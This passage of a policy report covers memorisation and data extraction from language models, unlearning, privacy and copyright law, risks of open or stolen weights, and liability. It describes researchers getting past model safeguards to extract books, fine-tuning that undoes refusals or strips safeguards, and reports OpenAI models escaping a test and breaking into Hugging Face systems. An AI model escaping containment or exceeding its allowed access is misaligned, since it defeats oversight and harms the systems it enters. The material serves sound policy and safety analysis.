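Repetition makes memorisation much more likely. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in the training data, but did so more often as the number of copies rose. Larger models also memorised more. On a test set with a deliberately high share of repeated passages, making a model ten times larger raised the proportion it could reproduce by 19 percentage points. A model with 1.3 billion weights completed 40 per cent of the passages, while a model of similar size trained on different text completed about 6 per cent, which shows that larger models weren't just better at guessing.

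The size of the training set matters too. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained some models on data with planted book passages, made-up biographies and other texts, each repeated up to 256 times, and matching models on data without them. The models memorised a text better when it made up a larger share of the data, so a password that appeared once in a small collection was more at risk than the same password in a large one. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern in very small models. Wei and colleagues also found that models could forget sensitive text that appeared only early in training.

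They therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training and to dilute it with more data. The advice on timing is based on models with 1 billion weights, far smaller than most commercial ones. Dilution may also mean collecting information about more people.

When two texts appear equally often in the training data, the more unusual one may leave a more specific trace in the model. A model can predict a common phrase from general patterns, but it can predict an unusual surname or a random account number only by retaining it. In practice, repetition often matters more than rarity, because an unusual text that appears once in trillions of tokens has little influence on the weights.

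### What researchers have recovered

The most detailed measurements concern books, because researchers can compare a model's output with the published text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the chance that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted the passage as memorised if that chance was at least 1 in 1,000. This is a strict test, because a model must give each correct token a probability of about 87 per cent on average to pass.

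Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exceptions were Meta's largest models, especially Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book and 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size from other developers had memorised about 4 and 6 per cent of *The Alchemist*. The researchers also got Llama to write out almost the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. As a check, they tested books published after Meta had finished gathering its training data, and the models reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotations.

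A model with a low average rate of memorisation can still have memorised most of a particular text. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer that reports a low average has therefore not shown that any particular person's data is safe.

Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing their training data, but these don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four hosted models on 13 books in August and September 2025. It counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, and recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, but the researchers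 had to get round the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. Retrieving the text cost about $1 to $120 per model.

These figures are the researchers' best results, and most of their attempts recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book. The researchers also used different settings for each model, so the figures don't show which company's model was safest.

Most people's phone numbers, unlike famous books, are not copied and quoted many times online. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested whether three models with up to 13 billion weights had memorised email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. When they gave the largest model the text that came before each item in its training data, it produced 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. These figures overstate memorisation, because the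 preceding text often revealed most of the answer. It might contain a fax number one digit different from the phone number, or a name from which the model could guess the email address. When the researchers excluded such cases, the success rate fell almost to zero.

But *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model couldn't have guessed email addresses from the prompt. The researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, 5,000 times without giving it any names or addresses. Its training data included staff emails from Enron, a collapsed American energy company, and over three runs, its replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from those emails.

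Repetition could explain the difference between the two results, since an Enron employee's address may appear in hundreds of messages. If so, someone whose phone number appears on one web page faces little risk from memorisation. The risk is higher for people whose details appear on many pages, such as the victims of a leak that thousands of sites have reposted.

### Ways to remove data

Developers have four main ways to respond when someone asks them to remove data from a model.

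| Method | What it removes | Cost | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining without the data | Everything the model learned from the deleted records | A complete new training run | Search the new training files for remaining copies |
| Retraining only the affected *shards*, or sections of the data | The same, if the developer finds every shard that held the records | Part of a training run, and usually some accuracy | Check which shards held the records, then search the new files |
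| Approximate unlearning | Some of the data's influence, with no guarantee of how much | A small fraction of a training run | Prompt the model for the data, and ideally compare it with a model that never had the data |
| Output filter | Nothing from the weights | Low, but the developer must keep the filter running | Try many prompts and count how often the data gets through |

Full retraining is the most reliable way to remove someone's data from a model, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request. A developer can instead collect deletion requests and leave those people's data out of its next model. Until then, the old model still contains whatever it memorised from that data.

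Sharding reduces the retraining needed to delete a person's data. Suppose a developer divides its training data into 20 equal shards, trains a separate part of the model on each, and combines the parts' answers. If one person asks for deletion and all of that person's data is in one shard, the developer retrains one part, or one twentieth of the model. The reduction is smaller when many people ask. If *n* people ask and each person's data is in one randomly chosen shard, the developer should expect to retrain 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) parts.

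| Requests handled together | Parts to retrain, on average | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Handling requests in batches still saves money, because handling 100 requests separately would cost as much as five full training runs. But the table's figures apply only if each person's data is in a single shard. Someone whose name appears across the web may have data in all 20, in which case the developer would have to retrain everything for even one request.

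Sharding also makes the model worse, because each part learns from only a twentieth of the data. The results of Wei and colleagues suggest that each part may also retain its own records more strongly than a single large model would, if models memorise a text better when it forms a larger share of their training data.

*Unlearning* usually means approximate unlearning, in which the developer adjusts the finished model, for example by training it further to make the unwanted passages less probable. This takes little compute, but it is hard to tell whether it has worked. The best test is to compare the model with one that was never trained on the data, as researchers can do with the Hubble models. A commercial developer rarely has such a model, because training one would mean doing the full retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

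The developer can instead prompt the model to see whether the data comes out, but the result depends on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues recovered 33 per cent of their test passages from one model when they supplied 50 tokens of the original text, and 65 per cent when they supplied 450. Cooper and colleagues recovered about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. A tester who used only short prompts might wrongly conclude that most of the book was gone.

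An output filter has the same weakness, since testers can't try every prompt, but it reduces leaks. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of the Harry Potter book, which is why Ahmed and colleagues recovered so little of the book from it. But to block someone's phone number, the developer has to keep a record of it, perhaps in scrambled form, even after the person has asked for its deletion.

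### Whether removed data comes back

Further training can bring back information that a developer thought it had removed. In 2024, the AI researchers Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used existing unlearning methods to make models forget a set of facts. They then trained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest, which the models couldn't work out from the first group. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy, which shows that the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

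Commercial developers more often train a model to refuse certain requests, and this suppression can fail in the same way. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 81 copyrighted books in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Before further training, GPT-4o reproduced an average of about 7 per cent of each book, and never more than 26 words in a row. After further training on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced long passages by more than 30 other authors, including up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books.

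The percentages need careful interpretation because Liu and colleagues counted any match of five or more words and combined 100 attempts for each excerpt. In the tests on other authors, about three quarters of the matching text was in runs of five to nine words. But runs of at least 50 words covered 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and the longest match in the study exceeded 460 words.

The Murakami novels couldn't have taught the models the text of other authors' books, so the models must already have contained it. Further training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect, but training on computer-generated stories had very little. The original version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reproduced a great deal of text. The version that Meta had trained to follow instructions reproduced almost none, but further training recovered most of the text.

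These were books rather than personal data, and the companies had suppressed the text without trying to unlearn it. Liu and colleagues therefore didn't test whether a good unlearning method would have prevented the text from being recovered. But their results show that a model's failure to produce some text, even when asked directly, is weak evidence that the text is gone from the model.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that lawmakers often expect unlearning both to remove the influence of particular data from a model's weights and to stop the model from producing certain outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

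Suppose Jane Smith asks a developer to remove her work email address, and the developer retrains the model without it. The model can still reveal the address to a user who knows her employer, by guessing jane.smith@ followed by the company's domain, because many of her colleagues' addresses follow that pattern. If the developer uses a filter instead, the model may stop giving out the address while the weights still contain it. Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning can't be a general solution for privacy, copyright or safety. It can still be useful, since making the address much harder to obtain protects Jane from most people who might look for it.

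### Whether the weights legally contain the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. That right can extend to a trained model if its weights contain personal data. Otherwise, a person can ask the developer to delete the training files or block an output, but can't demand changes to the weights.

In a July 2024 discussion paper, the data protection authority in Hamburg, Germany, argued that large language models do not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns the relations between them into numbers, which in the authority's view no longer carry information about an identifiable person. On this view, people have no right to erasure from the model itself, but they keep their rights over what users type into an AI system and what it produces.

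The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities should judge each claim of anonymity case by case (EDPB, 2024). According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data the developer used, or extract their data by querying the model.

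The measurements support the Board's approach. A model that can write out nearly a whole book clearly retains more than loose relations between tokens, so the Hamburg authority's argument is too broad. But the argument may be right about most people in most training sets, given how few contact details Luo and colleagues recovered. Developers have to show that extraction is very unlikely, which is difficult because the amount a tester recovers depends so much on the prompt.

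In copyright law, courts have considered the similar question of whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court found that two of OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in a form that users could reproduce, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court held this exception covered the preparation of training data but not the training itself.

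The Munich judges accepted that it is hard to remove data from a trained model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers might comply by using filters or by retraining future versions. But a filter would leave the lyrics in the weights, where the court found one of the infringing copies.

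Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" in this judgment by applying it to incidental memorisation, and so undermined the purpose of the exception for text and data mining. OpenAI has appealed. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), the appeal was still open when the same court largely sided with GEMA against the music generator Suno in July 2026.

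A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion about an image generator. The photo agency Getty Images claimed that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by bringing the weights of the model Stable Diffusion into the UK. According to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge found on the evidence that the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs. Mondaq adds that the judge was willing to treat a digital file as an "article" under the relevant law, but a file can be an infringing article only if it contains a copy.

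The two findings of fact could both be right, because they concern different models and different works, and memorisation varies with both. Even Stable Diffusion has memorised some images. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers recovered close copies of about 100 images from an early version, after trying the 350,000 that appeared most often in its training data. That rate is very low, so a judge could reasonably find that the model contained none of the photographs at issue.

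Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if nobody made an actual copy, so it could win without showing that the weights contain its photographs. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

Neither case settles how the GDPR applies to weights, because a court could decide that a model contains a song without deciding that it contains information about an identifiable person. Developers may be liable for a model's outputs whatever courts decide about its weights. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles.

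### Why publication ends the power to erase

The provider of a hosted model can respond to an erasure request by adding a filter the same day and replacing the model later. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a corrected version, but it can't recall copies of the old one. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from one website 105,029 times in May 2025, and Cooper and colleagues use 1 million as a cautious estimate of all downloads since its release.

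The GDPR requires a company that erases someone's data to tell everyone it has disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer that doesn't know who downloaded its model can't tell them. It might post a notice on the download page, but people who already have the file have little reason to return to it.

Filters don't help either, because anyone with the weights can run the model without them. Someone with the weights can also train the model further, as Liu and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 405B, and bring back text that the developer had hidden.

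Copyright law may also come to treat open-weight and hosted models differently. Taylor Wessing (2026) expects that, if Getty wins its appeal, Stability AI could be liable for the downloadable version of its model, which enters the UK, but presumably not for the web version, which runs on servers abroad. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones. The reason to distinguish them is stronger for personal data, because the provider of a hosted model can replace it after someone complains, while a provider that has released the weights can change only later versions.

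## Model weights that have been published or stolen

Once outsiders have a model's weights, its developer can't switch off or correct their copies, see how the copies are used, or ban anyone from using them. The developer also can't warn potential victims about misuse it would have seen on its own servers.

People can also remove the safeguards that a developer trained into open weights. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release in August 2025. *Beyond the Binary* notes that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further for an ordinary purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

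### Who can run a downloaded model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*). The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Spheron, *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud*, 2026), so they fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

Running the model is much harder than storing it. K3 consists largely of 896 sections called experts. It uses only 16 of them for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so a user has to keep all 896 in the fast memory of specialised chips called *accelerators* to get answers at a reasonable speed. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026), a Chinese article about the cost of running K3, estimates that 64 would cost more than 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more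 than a normal household supply can provide.

The model can run on less hardware than Moonshot recommends. The cloud company Hyperstack explains that Moonshot chose its recommendation for efficiency. *Kimi-K3*, a guide from the chipmaker NVIDIA, lists one setup with 32 of its H200 chips and another with 16 of its newer GB200s. The cloud company Lambda also ran the model on 16 chips.

Some people are trying to run K3 on cheaper equipment. In *Running Kimi K3 on 24 DGX Spark Systems*, a user of NVIDIA's online forum asked for advice on running it on 24 small desktop computers. At their launch price of $3,999 each, these would cost about $96,000 before networking. The user wasn't sure the plan was practical, but *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* mentions developers who reported success with groups of consumer graphics cards. Such a system may be too slow to serve thousands of customers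 or attack thousands of networks at once, but it could be fast enough for someone who wants a few answers.

Users can also rent accelerators. At $4 an hour each, 16 would cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. Many criminals could afford that, but they would need a cloud company to accept them as customers.

The cost of hardware becomes less of a barrier over time, because computing power generally gets cheaper while the weights stay the same. If the hardware needed to run K3 costs $2.4 million at first and the price halves every two and a half years, it will cost $600,000 after five years and $150,000 after ten. Prices can rise for a while when chips are scarce, but better software can reduce the number of chips a model needs. A regulator should therefore treat the cost of hardware as a delay, which is useful only if someone uses the time to prepare.

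### Controls after release

A download site can remove a model's files, but it has to act very quickly to limit the number of copies. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026), a Chinese article on the release of Moonshot's K3, lists six foreign providers of software or computing power that supported the model on the day it was published. Huawei had also adapted its Ascend accelerators to run K3. If Hugging Face had removed the files the next morning, commercial hosts would already have had them, and the removal would mainly have stopped people who didn't know where else to look.

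It is also unclear who has a duty to act. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American law doesn't settle whether sites such as Hugging Face are responsible for checking the models they distribute.

Controls on cloud hosting can achieve more. A company that runs K3 for customers has the powers over them that Moonshot gave up. Since few people can run K3 themselves, rules for hosts would reach most of its users. In 2024, the United States proposed requiring cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report some of those customers' AI training, but never brought the rules into force.

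Moonshot's licence gives it some control over companies that host K3. According to TechInformed, larger companies that offer K3 as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, while companies that use it only internally don't have to. Moonshot could sue a large host that breaks the terms, but a licence does little against anyone the developer can't identify or sue. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though Meta's licence prohibited military use.

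A government can also forbid companies or public bodies to use a particular model. A ban may make sense if the government fears that the model has a hidden flaw or that businesses will come to depend on a foreign supplier. It does little to prevent misuse, because companies that would use the model for crime are the least likely to obey.

### What export controls can reach

Governments can apply export controls to model weights, the chips that run them, or access to hosted models. Controls on weights that anyone can already download achieve almost nothing. American export rules generally exempt published software, and the Biden administration's 2025 rule on model weights covered only closed models. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective" and could disrupt innovation.

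Controls on chips can limit how many copies of a model a foreign organisation runs and what it trains next. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July 2026 to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply many goods to organisations on that list. Listing Moonshot might make it harder for the company to develop K3's successors, but it wouldn't affect copies of K3 that people already have.

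Access to a hosted model is easier to control because its provider can refuse a customer. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosting is a plausible one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict foreigners' access to two hosted Claude models, which led Anthropic to withdraw both. If courts accept that access to a model counts as an export, the department could order American cloud companies not to run K3 for certain foreign customers. Determined customers could probably still find hosts in other countries, including hosts that use Huawei's chips, though they might pay more or get slower service.

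China could restrict AI models before its companies release them. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and controllability, and that the government had not yet decided how to balance them. Banning the release of a future model could keep its weights inside the country, but a ban imposed even a day after release would probably fail.

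### Strengthening the likely targets

Fixing vulnerabilities in a hospital's software helps protect the hospital whether an attacker uses an open, stolen or hosted model. Uren reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July 2026. Researchers probably found many of them with AI, though nobody had confirmed this. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give security specialists access to their strongest models for such work.

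After a flaw is found, the hospital still has to install the repair. Publishing the repair can show attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who delays installing it at greater risk. Zhang adds that attackers need only one way in, while defenders must guard against all of them. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts expected AI to favour attackers in the short term.

For biological threats, Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A company that refuses a dangerous order blocks a physical step that the customer can't complete with a model alone. This fails if the customer can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.

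### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Before releasing a model, a developer can try to keep it from learning the most dangerous material. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and other researchers removed text about biological threats from the data they used to train small language models. These models did worse on questions about that subject than models trained on the unfiltered data, but about as well on other questions.

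The protection also lasted longer than safeguards that developers add after the main training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing it took up to 305 million tokens of further training, equivalent to about 2,300 books of 100,000 words each. Anyone undoing it would have to find a large amount of specialised text, although the computing power would be cheap for models this small. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool.

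Later results have been mixed. The protein study tested models trained on protein sequences rather than text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. This is encouraging, because larger models might have been better at compensating for the missing data.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by suppressing a subject during training as well as filtering it out. The study used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of further training to match an unfiltered model on medical text as one trained with filtering alone. K3 is 2,800 times larger, so the result may not carry over to models of its size, although the method's trade-offs improved as the models grew.

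*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on filtering. Two models can know equally little about a subject but learn it at very different speeds, much as a chemist would learn pharmacology faster than a historian. The study retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, one filtered and one unfiltered, and concluded that filtering may add little or no resistance once the comparison allows for differences in how the models' weights are arranged. Until other researchers settle the disagreement, a developer shouldn't rely on filtering alone to make a dangerous model safe to publish.

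### Moonshot's test of filtering

Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a version of K3 with much more training. It released the model's weights in November 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose as training continued. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the training text and to security tasks the model practised, and removed both while keeping general programming tasks.

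Moonshot then gave two versions of the model a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as Linux, and counted how many each could exploit within three attempts. The version trained without the removal exploited 90.5 per cent of them, and the released version exploited 81 per cent. The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released version could still exploit most of the flaws.

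The original K3 scored 33.3 per cent on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The extra training therefore raised the score by almost 48 points even without the security material, probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Filtering may work better for subjects that depend on specialised facts, such as the properties of a particular virus.

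Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent, so the removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that model's to below it. Moonshot met its aim on this test, but the aim allows open models to become steadily more dangerous as long as another model is more dangerous. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform about as well on three new simulated computer networks as a model that had been among the strongest closed ones in June.

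### Testing the model as an attacker would

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 and trained copies of the model to perform harmful tasks under controlled conditions, to see what misusers might turn it into. This is a better test of an open-weight model than checking whether the original refuses harmful requests, because the developer can't stop people from changing the model after release.

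The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory problems in biology, according to Zhang. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Other open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that the release might add some biological capability but posed no substantially greater danger than existing models.

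Özcan and colleagues object that this standard moves with each new release and that OpenAI applied it without external oversight. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". OpenAI's testers could try only the methods they knew in 2025, but people who downloaded the weights can try new methods for as long as they keep a copy.

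### When someone leaks or steals the weights

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan that anyone could use to download the weights. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July.

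Mistral AI had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. In both cases, the developer had given the weights to outsiders, so protecting its own servers would not have prevented the leak.

Theft is harder to respond to than publication in some ways. The developer of an open-weight model knows the release date and can warn defenders beforehand, while the victim of a theft may not know that anyone has a copy. Defenders can download a published model to study what it can do, but only the thief and the developer have a stolen one. The stolen model may also be more dangerous, because a developer that expects to keep a model on its own servers may rely on filters there and leave material in the training data that it would have removed before an open release.

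A thief who keeps the weights secret limits the number of people who can misuse them. An intelligence service may prefer secrecy, because publication would reveal the theft and give rivals the same model.

The American research organisation RAND set out five levels of protection in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level should probably stop the attackers named beside it and weaker ones.

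| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND concluded that the highest security level would require further research and probably help from government security agencies. The right level depends on who would want the weights. Level 3 might be enough for a model that mainly attracts criminals, but not for one whose theft a major power would make a national priority.

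The size of the weights helps defenders at every level. Transferring a file as large as K3's would take about three and a half hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and about two weeks at 10 megabits per second. A developer that limits the speed of outgoing traffic therefore has longer to notice a theft. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025. They are less useful against an employee who can carry the weights out on a hard drive.

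The best-known breaches of 2025 and 2026 did not include a confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights. This is weak evidence that none occurred, since a victim might not notice or might keep quiet. The main public accusation was of *distillation*, which means training one model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without copying its weights, so protecting the weights doesn't prevent it. Uren reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI and the researcher Nathan Lambert both doubted that distillation could account for the performance of Moonshot's K3.

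### The benefits of open weights

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. Because Llama's weights are open, researchers studying which books it had memorised could calculate exact probabilities, which is seldom possible with a hosted model. An outside audit is still incomplete if the developer keeps the training data secret, as many do.

Users can also keep sensitive data private by running an open-weight model on their own machines. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather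 than the usual days, without sending any of its data to another company. Providers of hosted models could reduce this problem by giving trusted investigators wider access, but investigators would still have to apply for it and share their data with the provider.

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that businesses also choose open weights because they are often cheaper and easier to adapt. A business that dislikes one host's prices can take the same model to another, though it may still depend on the developer in other ways. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give away weights to sell the products and services around them, much as Huawei did in telecommunications.

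People who have downloaded a model can also keep using it if its developer suddenly withdraws it. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM 5.2 the day after Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026, and advertised it as a model any business could run regardless of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on one from Alibaba.

No government or company can recall a model once others have copies of its weights. This makes misuse hard to stop, but it also protects a hospital that relies on the model from losing it. The hospital would still need its own hardware, and if the developer stopped supporting the model, it would have to find someone else to correct the faults.

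## Damages and fines after the harm

Even when a court can't recover stolen files or published weights, it can order the responsible company to pay. Payment compensates victims, and the prospect of paying deters carelessness. Irreversible harm undermines compensation more than deterrence, because money can't replace some of what victims lose.

A company that would have to pay $10 million for a leak has a reason to prevent it, even if the money could not repair the harm. The legal economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, argues that this deterrent effect is the main justification for liability, because insurance can compensate victims far more cheaply. He cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

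Damages and fines properly deter a company only if it expects to pay about as much as the harm it is likely to cause. Often it expects to pay less, because it has too little money or the victims can't prove their case.

### When regulation works better than liability

A government can regulate in advance, for example by requiring certain security measures, instead of waiting for harm and making the company pay. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; final version 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability.

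| Consideration | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than officials do | Officials know more than the company does |
| Ability to pay | The company could pay for the worst likely harm | The harm could exceed the company's assets |
| Likelihood of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them and have reason to sue | Victims can't identify the cause, or each loses too little to sue |
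| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so there would be few lawsuits | Checking companies in advance costs less than the lawsuits would |

Developers usually know more about their own models than officials do, which favours liability. Sometimes officials know more, such as when an intelligence agency discovers that a foreign government is trying to steal a developer's weights. Administrative costs often favour liability too, because licensing imposes costs on every developer, including those that would never have harmed anyone.

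The other two considerations favour regulation for the most serious irreversible harms. A disaster could cost more than a developer owns, and a crime may be impossible to trace to one downloaded model or leaked file.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone when regulators lack perfect information and some injurers escape paying. Regulation can require the precautions that officials know about, and liability gives companies a reason to take others.

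### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a company's product has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and the company could remove the risk for $5 million. The expected harm is $10 million, so the precaution is worth twice what it costs. But if the company has only $100 million, it can't lose more than that. It therefore expects to pay 1 per cent of that amount, or $1 million, and won't spend $5 million to avoid it. The company would need more than $500 million in assets before the precaution was worth buying for its own sake.

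Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company that has $100 million and is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may spend too little on safety, and may also build a plant that shouldn't exist.

The legal rule makes some difference. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, the more common rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a different precaution costs $4 million and halves the risk to 0.5 per cent. Under strict liability, a company would need more than $800 million in assets to find the precaution worthwhile, because it would still have to pay if the harm occurred. Under negligence, $400 million would be enough, because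 taking the precaution would free it from liability.

Under a negligence rule, though, a careful company pays nothing for harm that happens despite its care, so it has too little reason to do the risky activity less often. This matters for open-weight models if some releases would be dangerous no matter how carefully the developer prepared them.

These calculations assume that a company cares only about money it might have to pay. Real companies also worry about losing customers, and their managers may fear prosecution or want to avoid hurting people.

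### Compulsory insurance

A government could require the company to buy insurance for the full $1 billion. The effect depends on whether the insurer can check that the company has taken the precaution. The table leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Situation | Cost without the precaution | Cost with it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $100 million in assets | $1 million in expected liability | $5 million | Nothing |
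| Full insurance, and the insurer can check | $10 million premium | $5 million | Takes the precaution |
| Full insurance, but the insurer can't check | $10 million premium | $15 million | Nothing |

If the insurer can't check how careful the company is, it charges $10 million regardless, so the company gains nothing by being careful. The insurance requirement may still be useful, because a company that expects to earn less than $10 million from the product will abandon it.

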